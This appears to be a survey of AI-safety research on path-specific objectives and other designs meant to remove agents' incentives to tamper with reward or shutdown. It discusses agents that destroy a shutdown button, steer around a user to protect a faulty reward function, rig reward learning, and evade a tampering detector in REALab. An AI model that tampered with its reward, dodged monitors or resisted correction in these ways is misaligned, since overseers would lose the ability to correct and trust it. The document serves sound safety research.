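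Under a path-specific objective, a robot gains nothing by returning the scoring file to its baseline contents, so the sushi and vase failures do not carry over directly. The question of what happens to the agent's own earlier actions still applies.

*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) illustrates this with a self-driving car that has to reach the end of a straight road. Once the car has accelerated, it will run a red light and hit a pedestrian if the agent does nothing. The agent incurs the stepwise penalty for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not the collision follows. Hitting the pedestrian is then the default, so braking would count as a deviation. A baseline that starts with the car standing still gives the agent a reason to brake.

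A path-specific agent can also keep acting on the results of an earlier accident, as the ice-cream agent did. Suppose the warehouse robot can shelve a parcel for Θ points or sweep the floor for 5, and Θ is 1. On Monday it takes a random exploratory action that changes Θ to 10. If Tuesday's stand-in value for Θ comes from Monday morning, shelving is worth 1 point, so the robot sweeps. If it comes from the present step, shelving is worth 10, so the robot shelves, and Monday's edit determines what it does from then on. In either case the robot has no reason to repair the file, because the repair would benefit it only through the blocked path.

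A more accurate baseline can include the interference sooner. If Monday's random action merely scheduled an edit to Θ for Wednesday, a fixed state read on Tuesday still contains the old Θ, but a policy baseline simulated on Tuesday includes the edit because the schedule is part of Tuesday's state.

Going back to the start of the episode avoids this inheritance, but the comparison gets worse as time passes. If the default is to do nothing, the designer has to ask what Θ would be after a month in which the robot never moved. The manager might have closed the aisle and set the rate to zero, and then all the robot's real work on parcels would score nothing. Farquhar and colleagues criticise an earlier method on similar grounds. They attribute its poor performance over many steps to comparison environments that drift away from the real one after they start, instead of matching the real state at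 each decision.

A start-of-episode inaction baseline also depends on how much time has passed. This violates the Markov property, the assumption in standard algorithms that the present state contains everything relevant. Vika proposes either drawing one baseline state at random from the inaction future or computing a single penalty at the start.

She also suggests a hybrid that restarts the inaction baseline whenever the agent receives a reward for its task. This works if such rewards are rare and reliable. In a test for tampering, however, the reward may itself result from tampering, and restarting at that point would make the altered scoring file part of the baseline. Restarting after a person has checked the file would avoid this.

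The car example also shows that doing nothing is not always a neutral default. In a comment on Vika's post, a researcher writing as TurnTrout suggested training a "dumber" policy and using it as the stepwise comparison, since it would routinely brake at red lights. This policy meets the second condition as long as the designer stops training it before training the agent, but the designer then has to trust whatever it learned.

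### Stand-ins from the agent's own behaviour

In *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, Taylor and Olah (2016) consider an agent that should choose an action A to get a good outcome C while ignoring any effect that passes through B, which might be the source code of its reward program. They take the stand-in value for B from the agent's own distribution over actions, so they need no separate default.

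Let d be the distribution from which the agent currently picks its actions and d′ a possible replacement. The value of d′ is

$$v_d(d')=\mathbb{E}\big[U(C)\big],\quad A\sim d,\;\;A'\sim d',\;\;B\sim P(B\mid do(A)),\;\;C\sim P(C\mid do(A'),do(B))$$

To compute it, draw an action A from the current distribution and let it determine B. Then draw a second action A′ independently from the replacement, set B by hand to the value just found, and let A′ determine everything else. A distribution d is a solution if no replacement has a higher value than d itself:

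$$d\in\arg\max_{d'}v_d(d')$$

A′ cannot affect B, so the agent has nothing to gain through the blocked channel. But B depends on the agent's policy, which breaks the second condition. The agent is therefore looking for a distribution that is the best response to itself, like a Nash equilibrium in game theory. Taylor and Olah show that a solution always exists, using Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which is also used to prove that Nash equilibria exist.

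In one example game, an AI makes paperclips and a person can shut it down with a button. B is whether the button ends up pressed. If the button is not pressed, utility is the number of paperclips, and if it is pressed, utility depends on whether the AI has shut down cooperatively. The last column of the table combines each action with the button state it actually causes.

| Action | Button afterwards | Utility if unpressed | Utility if pressed | Real utility |
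|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shut down at once | unpressed | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 2. Press the button, then shut down | pressed | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 3. Make 10 paperclips | pressed | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | unpressed | 9 | 0 | 9 |

An ordinary maximiser destroys the button. Let p be the probability that the button is pressed given the agent's current behaviour. Under Taylor and Olah's objective, the four actions score 10p, 5p, 10(1 − p) and 9(1 − p).

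No single action is a best response to itself. An agent that always shuts down leaves the button unpressed, so p = 0 and making 10 paperclips would score more. An agent that always makes 10 paperclips gets p = 1, and shutting down would score more. Pressing the button also gives p = 1, where shutting down scores 10 and pressing scores 5. Destroying the button gives p = 0, where making 10 paperclips scores 10 and destroying the button scores 9.

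The only solution is a mixture of actions 1 and 3. The agent has to be indifferent between them, so 10p = 10(1 − p) and p = 1/2. Only action 3 leads to a press, so the agent makes paperclips half the time and shuts down the other half. It neither presses nor destroys the button, as intended. Its score is 5, but its real utility is zero in every run, because the person presses the button if and only if the agent has made paperclips.

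A commenter reduced the problem to an even smaller game. The agent outputs 0 or 1, an opponent sees the output and copies it, and the agent earns 1 point if the two differ. The real reward is always 0, but the objective assigns 0.5 to flipping a coin.

With a fixed default, the agent in the paperclip game would always take the same action. If the default is to shut down, the stand-in is an unpressed button and the agent makes 10 paperclips. The person then always presses the button, so the stand-in is wrong every time. The mixture gets the frequency of presses right, although it is also wrong about the button in each run.

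In this game, training can also fail to settle when the stand-in follows the policy. Suppose the agent starts by shutting down, and each round it switches to the best action given the previous round's button. It will alternate between shutting down and making paperclips forever.

Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, study a similar loop, in which a system's prediction of an event changes the event's probability. The system treats that probability as fixed while it improves the prediction, so it can settle only on predictions that match the probabilities they produce. Repeatedly resetting the prediction to the new probability converges from any starting point if each change in the prediction moves the probability by at most some fixed fraction of that change. This kind of guarantee is not available in the paperclip game, because the best response jumps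 from one extreme to the other.

### Repeated games and warning signs

The problem gets harder when the AI acts several times and can see the button. Taylor and Olah consider a ten-step version. At each step the AI can make a paperclip, shut down for good, press the button or destroy it. The person presses the button once there are 8 paperclips. Utility is the number of paperclips if nobody presses the button, and otherwise the number of steps the AI spends shut down.

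They first proposed a solution in which the agent makes 7 paperclips half the time and 8 the other half, then shuts down, for a score of 5. The discussion under their post contains a better response. If there is a 50 per cent chance that someone presses the button after the eighth step, the agent can make 8 paperclips and then check the button. If it has been pressed, the agent shuts down for the last two steps and scores 2. If not, it makes two more paperclips and scores 10. The average is 6, so the proposed mixture was not a solution.

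A later comment gives a mixture that avoids this objection. Shutting down at once scores 10p, and making paperclips while watching the button scores 10(1 − p) + 2p. The two scores are equal at p = 5/9, so the agent makes paperclips with probability 5/9 and shuts down at once with probability 4/9. Its score is 50/9, or about 5.6, but its real expected utility is 10/9, or about 1.1.

Another difficulty is that the objective does not account for evidence that a press is coming. In one example from the discussion, the agent sees a fair coin land and makes either a paperclip or a staple, and then someone presses the button if the coin landed heads. A paperclip is worth 3 if the button is pressed, a staple is worth 2 if it is not, and anything else is worth nothing. The sensible policy is to make paperclips on heads and staples on tails, which earns 2.5 on average. But the objective samples the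 button's state independently of the coin, with a one-half chance of a press. A paperclip therefore always scores 1.5 and a staple always scores 1, so the agent makes paperclips even on tails and earns only 1.5 on average.

The participants disagreed about whether this was a fault. One argued that the coin matters only through the button, so an agent that ignores effects through the button should also ignore the coin. The reply was that the designer wants to stop the agent from *influencing* the button but still wants it to respond to signs that someone is about to press it.

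Pearl's definition satisfies both wishes in this example. It computes the stand-in within the same episode, using the same random terms, so if the coin landed heads, the button is pressed under any default action. The agent follows the coin and still gets no credit for touching the button. Taylor and Olah's independent draw breaks the link between the coin and the stand-in, much as the random draw in an interventional effect broke the link between a day's parcel and that day's points.

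*A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, a reply to Taylor and Olah, goes back to a separate distribution for B that the designer specifies in advance. Given background evidence e, an action a then scores

$$\sum_b P(b\mid e)\;\mathbb{E}[u\mid b,a,e]$$

One commenter noticed that an agent could exploit this formula by buying a lottery ticket and arranging to press the button if the ticket loses. The button then stays unpressed only if the ticket wins. Suppose the ticket has a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning 1,000 points, and the designer's distribution gives an unpressed button a probability of one half. The plan scores at least 500, though its real value is about 1. The formula goes wrong because it conditions on observing b when it should set b by hand. If the button is set to unpressed by hand, the ticket still wins only one time in a thousand.

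Another problem with setting b by hand, which Taylor and Olah's proposal avoids, is that the designer's distribution may not match what the agent does. If the distribution describes an agent that acts at random, and people never shut such an agent down, then the trained agent will assign zero probability to a button press and won't check the button.

One option considered in the discussion of the note was to let the agent update the distribution over time to account for its past actions and the warning signs they caused. The worry was that the agent might not keep this rule. Early on, it scores its plans using the current probabilities for B and treats them as independent of its actions, so it may prefer to turn itself into an agent that keeps those probabilities forever and ignores later evidence about the button.

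## Which earlier safeguards block the same paths?

Researchers had considered agents that keep their current way of scoring outcomes long before path-specific objectives existed. In 2007 Jürgen Schmidhuber was designing programs that could rewrite any part of their own code, including the reward function. His remedy, as Everitt and colleagues describe it, was to have the program judge every simulated future by its reward function at the time of choosing. They call this current-reward-function optimisation. Like several later designs, it blocks the path through Θ in much the same way as a path-specific objective.

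### Scoring the future with today's reward function

A standard agent adds up rewards that each depend on whatever reward function is in force at the time. A current-reward-function agent choosing at time k instead adds up

$$\sum_{t>k}R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

This sum uses the present value of Θ in place of every later value. An edit to the scoring file changes the later values, so it doesn't affect the sum. If a parcel earns one point today, the warehouse robot counts every future parcel at one point and gains nothing by raising the rate.

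That closes A → Θ → R. Another path runs through the agent's own later decisions, because its next action will maximise whatever reward function it has by then:

A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃

Here R₃ is the reward that the *first* reward function gives to the state at time 3. Agents that plan with this path behave very differently from agents that don't. In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, the initial reward function wrongly favours rocks.

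An agent that anticipates changes to its own goals can predict that passing the user will lead it to deliver the diamond. Its present reward function values the diamond at −1 and the two rocks at +2, so it walks around the user, leaves both parameter tiles alone and gathers rocks. The agent protects a faulty reward function from the person trying to fix it, even though it has no interest in a higher reward number for its own sake.

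If an agent ignores the change to its reward function, it plans as if its current function will govern all its later actions. It also sets out for the rocks. But the shortest route crosses the user's tile and the detour takes two extra moves, so the agent crosses the tile, receives the corrected function and gathers diamonds. This result depends partly on the layout. The agent's objective gives it no reason to avoid or seek a correction, so if the user stood in a far corner, it would probably gather rocks for the whole episode.

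Ignoring future changes can also make an agent work against itself, for instance by pushing rocks into the goal area and later clearing them out to make room for diamonds. An agent that anticipates changes avoids this waste and protects its reward function from accidents. Everitt and colleagues therefore leave the choice to the designer, who must decide whether such protection matters more than being able to make corrections. A designer may also make this choice unknowingly when picking a learning algorithm. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some variants of SARSA, which learns from the action the agent actually takes next, naturally anticipate changes. Q-learning, which assumes the agent will next take the action that looks best, may naturally ignore them.

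### Three assumptions about the reward function

The argument that a current-reward-function agent will at most preserve its reward function needs three assumptions. Each corresponds to arrows that must be missing from the diagram.

The reward function has to be *private*, meaning it affects the rest of the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents can read the reward function, a robot may rewrite it to convince them that the robot will cooperate. The benefit then reaches the robot through the ordinary state S, and the frozen reward function counts it in full.

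The reward function also has to be *uninformative* about how the state will develop. Otherwise an agent that anticipates changes to the function may edit it just to see how the user reacts, because the reaction could reveal something useful. An agent that ignores changes doesn't need this assumption, since it plans as if it will never observe a later reward function.

Finally, the function has to be *state-based*, meaning that the reward at a given moment depends only on the state at that moment and not on the reward function then in force. The warehouse designer could break this condition by adding a well-meant penalty of 5 points for every day the scoring file differs from today's version. Rewards under today's function would then depend on tomorrow's file, so even a robot that ignores changes to its own goals would gain by locking out the manager who wants to correct the file.

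Current-reward-function optimisation also leaves the reward program's inputs unprotected. If the frozen reward function takes a camera image as input, the agent can still raise its reward by taping a picture of a diamond to the lens. Everitt and colleagues discuss Bill Hibbard's proposal to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from the image. The picture then need not raise the reward, because an agent that knows it put up the picture can still believe that the diamond is elsewhere.

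The reward function must then read those beliefs correctly, but retraining can change how the agent encodes them. One version of the agent's predictive model might store 90 per cent confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained version might store it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first version would encourage the opposite behaviour in the second, although nothing in the world had changed. The designer therefore has to evaluate the future with the current predictive model as well as the current reward function.

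### Learning a reward function without steering it

An agent that ignores changes to its reward function accepts corrections but never prepares for them. Other designs have the agent learn its reward function, so it can plan for what it may find out, but the agent may steer the learning towards a function that is easy to satisfy.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks one parent for career advice and adopts whatever reward function the answer implies. The child gets a reward of 10 for being a banker and 1 for being a doctor. The table gives the expected reward from asking each parent, under three beliefs about what the parents would answer.

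| The child's belief about the parents | Ask the mother | Ask the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either career is equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | uninfluenceable |
| They answer independently, and either career is equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother says banker, the father says doctor | 10 | 1 | riggable |

In an uninfluenceable process, the right reward function is a fact about the environment, and the agent's actions only help to discover it. If μ is the environment and h the full history of actions and observations, then

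$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

The agent's actions appear only in the last factor, as part of the evidence about which environment it is in. An unriggable process meets a weaker condition, that the *expected* reward function is the same whatever policy the agent follows. The middle row of the table satisfies this because the child's influence cancels when we average over families. But in a family where the mother would answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's choice of which parent to ask still determines the career.

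Cancelling on average can leave room for manipulation, as Armstrong and colleagues show with a chess example. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white and earns 1 point if white wins, or plays black and earns 1 point if black wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the colours. Each function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the swap makes the point much easier to earn, because the agent now gets it by losing.

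Pearl's procedure would catch this, because it computes the stand-in with the same random terms. If the default is not to swap and the coin lands heads, the stand-in rewards a win for white, and the agent plays white to win.

Riggable processes can even lead an agent to accept a certain loss under every reward function it is considering in order to influence which one it learns. Suppose that in the last row of the table, visiting the mother reduces the reward by 1 point. A banker's reward falls from 10 to 9 and a doctor's from 1 to 0, so the visit is a loss in either career. The child still visits her, because 9 as a banker is better than 1 as a doctor.

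### Direct learning

Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to build an uninfluenceable process. In one, direct learning, the agent maximises the intended reward R(S;Θ\*) while treating Θ\* as a fixed unknown. User feedback affects the objective only as evidence about Θ\*. No arrow leads from the agent's actions to Θ\*, so there is no path to block and no need for a stand-in. In the gridworld, an agent that knows the user is trustworthy visits the user as soon as it can and then gathers diamonds. It would not change its estimate of Θ\* based on a source it knew to be unreliable.

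The protection depends on the agent's model of how feedback relates to Θ\*. Nobody observes Θ\*, so the agent can't learn this model from data, and the designer has to write it. Designers commonly assume that users act more or less rationally in pursuit of the task. That assumption may fail for feedback the agent has tampered with, such as an answer it obtained by a threat.

A small shortcut can also turn the design into an agent that ignores changes to its reward function. This happens if the programmer infers a best guess of Θ\* from the data so far and evaluates every simulated future with that guess, because the calculation then leaves out what the agent would learn along the way. A correct implementation has to work out, for each simulated future, what the agent would believe about Θ\* by the end of it.

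### The counterfactual reward function

The other construction scores the states that the agent really brings about with the reward function that the user *would* have installed if a fixed safe policy had been acting:

$$\sum_t R(S_t;\tilde\Theta_t),\qquad \tilde\Theta_t=\text{the value of }\Theta_t\text{ under }\pi^{\text{safe}}$$

This closes A → Θ → R. The stand-in comes from a second, imagined history that starts at the beginning of the episode. Suppose the safe policy in the gridworld walks to the user and stays there. An agent that has learned how the user makes updates can predict that this policy would have received the diamond-gathering function, so the agent gathers diamonds. The design doesn't require modeling Θ\* by hand, but the agent must be able to learn how the user makes updates, and the user must make them the same way in both histories.

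Such an agent may ignore a real correction. If the safe policy stood still instead, it would never reach the user's tile, and the counterfactual reward function would still reward rocks. The agent would then gather rocks even after a real visit to the user. The same can happen in the warehouse if the safe policy is to stay idle. Suppose the robot's sorting damages the floor and the manager then deducts points for damage. An idle robot would have caused no damage and prompted no deduction, so the counterfactual reward function doesn't include one, and the manager's correction has no effect.

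Direct learners can also disregard corrections, for a different reason. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) reviews work on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a form of direct learning in which the system infers a person's values from their actions. Such a system follows instructions if the person is sufficiently rational. If the person is less rational or the system's initial beliefs are wrong, it may infer that an instruction carries little information and ignore it. Corrections should be able to repair wrong initial beliefs, among other errors.

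### The incentive to find out more

Both constructions leave one path through the user's feedback open. The agent's later decisions depend on what it has learned, so its actions can increase its reward by making the feedback more informative:

A₁ → D₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃

Here D₂ is what the user tells the agent. The incentive to obtain this information is usually welcome, because it gives the agent a reason to ask questions, which an agent that ignores changes lacks. But the incentive doesn't depend on how the agent gets its answers, and Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user. An uninfluenceable agent can't steer which reward function it infers, but it can still speed up its learning by undesirable means.

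They suggest combining the approaches, so that the agent would learn the reward function in an uninfluenceable way while ignoring the possibility that someone might change the learning process itself. It would then have no incentive to resist such a change. If the learning went wrong, the user could replace it with a process that always returns the current function, which would turn the agent into the kind that gathers diamonds after passing the user.

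### Feedback about a different action

These designs depend on what the reward function would have been. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) leave the reward process as it is and change which action the feedback is about. Their agents learn from approval, which is a supervisor's overall judgement of an action, including its later consequences. The agent maximises approval one step at a time.

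At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one of them, a, and asks the supervisor about the other, k, which they call the query. The state s′ that results from a may corrupt the answer. If it adds some amount $c_{s'}$, the agent receives

$$\tilde d=\delta(s,k)+c_{s'}$$

where δ(s,k) is the supervisor's true approval. The policy-gradient version then changes the policy's parameters θ by

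$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,\tilde d\,g(k),\qquad g(k)=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)$$

where α is the learning rate and g(k) is the direction in which θ has to move to make k more likely. The update makes the *query* more or less likely, although the action that the agent carried out caused any corruption. Because the two draws are independent, the corruption contributes

$$\mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}[g(k)]=0$$

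to the expected update. The second factor is always zero, because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1 and raising some of them lowers others. On average, the agent learns as if nobody had touched the feedback.

In the warehouse example, suppose the supervisor's approval is 1 for sorting and 0 for editing, and an edit adds 10 to whatever feedback arrives next. The robot does each half of the time. If the feedback always concerned the action just taken, sorting would receive 1 and editing 10. With separate queries, half of the answers about each action arrive after an edit, which adds 5 to both averages. Sorting then averages 1 + 5 = 6 and editing 0 + 5 = 5, which preserves the true difference of 1 in the supervisor's approval.

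This relies on the corruption adding the same amount to every answer. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandising actions, which raise the feedback for queries about themselves. If the edit added 10 points only to answers about editing, those answers would average 5 and answers about sorting would average 1. A corruption that replaced every answer with the same number would leave nothing to learn from.

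They also found that tampering can return even without a causal path from the query to the corruption. Their Q-learning version keeps a running estimate of the approval for each action. At any moment the query and the action are independent, but both depend on the policy, which changes during training and so acts as a confounder. When the policy favours tampering, the agent both tampers and asks about tampering more often, so inflated answers accumulate in the estimate for tampering.

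To correct for this, the algorithm gives more weight to updates from unlikely queries. Each version was run 100 times on a two-action example with the same payoffs as the warehouse above. With the correction, the agent's estimates favoured the desired action on more than 80 per cent of steps in 98 runs. That happened in 15 runs without the correction, and in none when the agent received feedback on the action it had just taken. A learning algorithm may therefore fail to settle on honest behaviour even when there is no directed path.

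### Block registers and apples

Uesato and colleagues tested the idea in REALab, a set of simulated three-dimensional environments from a companion paper by Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020). In an ordinary simulator, the reward reaches the agent through a channel the agent can't touch, but in REALab it passes through physical objects in the environment. These are usually two blocks, and the distance between them stores a number. If the agent pushes one block, it falsifies the next reading, and pushing the other falsifies all later readings.

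In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 point. It can also unlock a door to a large apple worth 10, which ends the episode. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| How the agent learned | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
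| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards through a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row is a useful baseline because that agent had nothing to gain from the blocks but still disturbed them in 6 per cent of episodes. Decoupled approval with policy gradients tampered no more often than that. Most of the improvement over the standard agent came from switching to approval, before decoupling was added. The approval agents tampered with blocks they came across on their way to the apples but didn't go out of their way to reach them. Adding decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering.

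The detector result supports the earlier worry about penalties. The detector caught every episode with tampering by a standard agent that had not trained against it. An agent that had trained against it learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered without triggering the detector in 46 per cent of episodes.

These 2020 experiments assume a supervisor who already knows which actions are good, because the approval came from a network that had learned the task from true rewards. Each result averages only two training runs. In another REALab task, decoupling made no visible difference, and both kinds of approval agent tampered in 1 to 3 per cent of episodes. However, the approval signal itself discouraged tampering in that task but not in the main one, so the main task is the better test of decoupling.

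### Indifference to being switched off

Researchers have used similar methods to stop an agent from interfering with a shutdown instruction. Utility indifference adds compensation to the agent's utility if the instruction comes, so that being switched off has the same utility as carrying on. Causal indifference instead scores the agent's actions with the instruction set by intervention. Carey and Everitt call causal indifference a kind of path-specific objective, in which the human's instruction is the variable on the blocked path.

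To illustrate the difference, suppose the warehouse robot gets a reward of 8 if nobody presses its stop button. If somebody does, it gets 3 for stopping cleanly with a working brake and 0 if the brake is broken. Maintaining the brake reduces the robot's reward by 1.

After a press, utility indifference tops up the reward to 8, whether or not the brake works. The robot therefore gets 7 if it looks after the brake and 8 if it doesn't, so it neglects the brake. For decisions made before the press, the compensation works like a path-specific objective whose stand-in is always "unpressed". This matches one of the failures Carey and Everitt report from earlier work, that utility-indifferent agents had no incentive to preserve equipment they would use only during shutdown. Such agents also have no reason to avoid building other agents that can't be shut down.

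With causal indifference, let p be the probability of a press in the designer's stand-in distribution. The robot's two options score

$$\text{maintain: }\;8(1-p)+3p-1\qquad\qquad\text{neglect: }\;8(1-p)$$

so it maintains the brake whenever p is above one third. The robot prepares for shutdown without any incentive to cause or prevent it, but only if the designer sets p high enough.

Causal indifference gives the agent no reason to help people give the right instruction. Carey and Everitt's running example is a chatbot trained to keep a person talking for as long as possible. With the person's instruction set by hand, the chatbot gains nothing by talking them out of leaving or by telling them something that would make them want to leave. Blocking the path through the instruction therefore does not ensure that the person is *vigilant*, which Carey and Everitt define as requesting shutdown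 whenever, given what the person knows, letting the agent continue would be worse for them on average. They prove that an agent benefits the person, or at least does no harm on average, if it ensures vigilance, obeys the shutdown request and can always be shut down without a loss.

Koen Holtman's counterfactual planning applies the same idea to plans with many steps. The designer specifies a planning world that deliberately differs from the real one, and the agent takes the action in reality that would be best in the planning world. If people can update the agent's reward function through a terminal, the planning world can be one in which the current function stays in force, so the agent gains nothing there by interfering with the terminal. This is close to a current-reward-function agent that ignores changes. Because the agent plans for a world without updates, it also has little reason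 to keep the terminal working.

### Does one framework cover them all?

Farquhar and colleagues claim that path-specific objectives unify and generalise these proposals. In their terms, current-reward-function optimisation holds the delicate state at its present value. The counterfactual reward function and decoupled approval both use a policy baseline, but in decoupled approval the trusted policy is the agent's own. They also include Armstrong and colleagues' proposal to base the reward function on what would have happened if the agent had not acted. All of these proposals score an action with a value that the action could not have changed, but they otherwise fit the path-specific framework to varying degrees.

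Current-reward-function optimisation blocks the same paths for only one of its two agents, the one that ignores changes to Θ. When Farquhar and colleagues score an action, the agent's later policy also uses the stand-in value of Θ, so the action can't affect later decisions by changing Θ. The other agent, which walks around the user, evaluates the future with the same frozen reward function as the first, but its plans account for how the real Θ will affect its later actions, so it has an incentive to control Θ.

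The framework improves on the original design in one respect. It puts the stand-in wherever any function would read Θ, including functions that describe how other agents react, so a robot gains nothing by rewriting its reward function to impress them. The 5-point penalty for a changed file also no longer affects the robot's choices, because the file doesn't change in the simulation. A path-specific objective therefore doesn't need the assumptions that the reward function is private and state-based.

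The counterfactual reward function uses an imagined history that begins with the episode, while the policy baseline in Farquhar and colleagues' framework starts again from the real state at every decision. Once the manager deducts points for floor damage, the deduction is part of that real state, so a path-specific agent takes it into account from the next decision onwards. But the restarted baseline also includes any earlier tampering, which the counterfactual reward function would have excluded.

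The translation also removes the agent's incentive to ask questions. If the designer marks the user's feedback as delicate, the path-specific objective cuts every arrow into it, so the agent gets no credit for making that feedback more informative. Direct learning fits the framework least well, because it has neither a default action nor a stand-in value. Its safety comes from placing the intended reward function where the agent's actions can't affect it, and from the designer's model of how feedback relates to that function.

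Decoupled approval conflicts with the framework's rule that a stand-in should not depend on the policy under training, since Farquhar and colleagues describe it as a baseline that uses that policy. This dependence can go wrong, as it does in uncorrected Q-learning. Uesato and colleagues needed separate proofs for their algorithms, and those proofs assume that the corruption adds the same amount to every answer. A path-specific objective computed in simulation doesn't need this assumption. With waiting as the default, it scores an edit using the unedited scoring file, so even a self-aggrandising edit gains nothing. But it requires a simulator and a diagram that marks the delicate state, whereas decoupled approval requires only a second draw from the policy and a supervisor who can judge an action that the agent didn't take.

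Farquhar and colleagues also identify an unstated assumption in the earlier proposals. Each proposal removes the agent's incentive to influence some part of the world, which makes the agent safe only if that part is stable.

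## Does an agent without the incentive leave the reward process alone?

Suppose the warehouse robot can sort parcels carefully or fast. It delivers four parcels if it sorts carefully and five if it sorts fast, but fast sorting jolts the scoring console and lowers the rate from 2 points per parcel to 1. A standard robot scores 8 by sorting carefully and 5 by sorting fast, so it sorts carefully and the rate stays at 2. A path-specific objective calculates both scores at the undisturbed rate, which gives 8 for careful sorting and 10 for fast sorting. A robot with this objective therefore sorts fast and lowers the rate, even though it has no incentive to control it.

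The objective removes the robot's reasons to raise the rate and also its reasons to protect it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) makes a similar point about people. A system without an incentive to change someone's preferences may still change them incidentally, and it has no incentive to preserve them either. Krueger et al. often prefer this to an incentive to preserve preferences, because people should be able to change their minds in response to good arguments. But how much an indifferent agent changes by accident depends on what it is acting on.

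### The puzzle box

Farquhar and colleagues call a variable stable if side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. They compare a delicate but stable variable to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but not when someone fumbles with it at random or even uses it as a mallet. A path-specific objective removes the agent's reason to manipulate the variable deliberately. That protects a stable variable, but not one that the agent is likely to disrupt by accident.

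They suggest that it may be reasonable to assume stability for systems that a designer can isolate, such as the implementation of a reward function, and for systems that already withstand competing pressures, such as political preferences. The first suggestion depends on how good the isolation is. A reward program on a separate computer is probably safe from a robot that shelves parcels, but a coding agent that tidies its disk could delete a scoring file stored there even if it has no interest in its score.

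A single harmful accident can show that a variable is unstable, but proving that one is stable remains an open problem. Farquhar and colleagues also point out that a manipulable variable can't be stable under every possible behaviour. If some sequence of actions harms it, an agent could carry out that sequence for an unrelated reason. Stability is therefore a matter of degree and depends on what the agent is likely to do.

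### When the best post also changes minds

Carey and colleagues proposed a recommender that is rewarded for the clicks a model predicts from users' original opinions. Holtman illustrated its behaviour with a system that chooses a sequence of five links and shows each later link only after the user clicks the previous one. Users click a link about cats half the time. They click a first link about pandas only 40 per cent of the time, but after reading one panda post they click every later panda link.

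The table gives the expected number of clicks. The last row changes the example so that pandas attract 60 per cent of users from the start.

| Sequence | Score using original opinions | Actual clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Five cat posts | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five panda posts, 40% initial interest | 0.66 | 2.00 |
| Five panda posts, 60% initial interest | 1.38 | 3.00 |

In Holtman's version, a recommender trained on actual clicks shows pandas and the path-specific recommender shows cats, so blocking the path prevents the manipulation. When initial interest in pandas is 60 per cent, both recommenders show pandas. The path-specific one chooses them because users already like them, but it changes users' opinions just as much as the other one.

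Farquhar and colleagues call such effects incentivised side effects. In their example, a user's current views make radicalising content the most interesting available. Holtman also noted that if every available post changes opinions, the system will change them whichever post it chooses.

### Armstrong and Gorman's objection

In the panda example, the system calculates its blocked score correctly. But in 2021 Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman argued that a system that has to learn how to calculate that score may get it wrong, and may then behave as if the path had not been blocked.

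They started from Carey and colleagues' recommender but used a different example, a system that recommends opponents to new players of a mobile game. The system's reward is the amount the player then spends. A longsword and a flashy mace are equally useful, but the mace costs more. Players who lose to an opponent with the mace come to overrate it and buy one. To remove the incentive to influence players this way, the designer marks the player's ranking of weapons as delicate and scores each match using the player's original ranking.

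However, the match also teaches the player how to use the opponent's weapon. Suppose the longsword costs 5 coins and the mace 20.

| Opponent's weapon | Weapon the player learns to use | Player's ranking | Player spends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | longsword | equally good | 5 |
| Mace | mace | mace is better | 20 |
| Mace, with the original ranking as stand-in | mace | equally good | never observed |

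The system must predict the last row, and its data fit two explanations. If players buy the weapon they rank highest and choose the cheaper one in a tie, the answer is 5. If they buy the weapon they have learned to use, the answer is 20. A system that adopts the second explanation uses the player's skill as a proxy for the ranking, so it gives the mace match the same score as before the designer changed the objective and keeps arranging that match.

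If the flashy weapon were another sword, both opponents would teach the same skill. The longsword match would then show what a player with that skill and the original ranking buys, and the blocked objective would work as intended. The problem arises because ranking and skill are statistically dependent. More data of the same kind does not help if the combination in the last row never occurs.

Rare occurrences of the missing combination may not help much either. Armstrong and Gorman imagine a player, an artist, who doesn't notice how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. That player supplies the combination, and the system may then choose everyone's opponents based on what that one player did.

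The objection is weaker for a scoring file than for a person's preferences. A designer with access to the reward program can fill in a missing combination of parcels and points by running the program on those inputs, but nobody can give a player a new skill and an old ranking in the same way.

Holtman responded by marking the skill as delicate too. With both ranking and skill held at their original values, the system gains nothing through either by choosing the mace match. But if a designer kept doing this for every variable that carries information about the ranking, the system would gradually lose its ability to raise spending, and Holtman remarked that choosing opponents at random would be easier.

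### A new name and a remaining disagreement

One of the researchers behind control incentives agreed that an agent can still influence a variable it has no control incentive for, especially when the variable shares information with the reward. In reply to the criticism, Everitt and colleagues renamed the concept "instrumental control incentive", which makes clear that it covers control only as a means to reward, not as a side effect.

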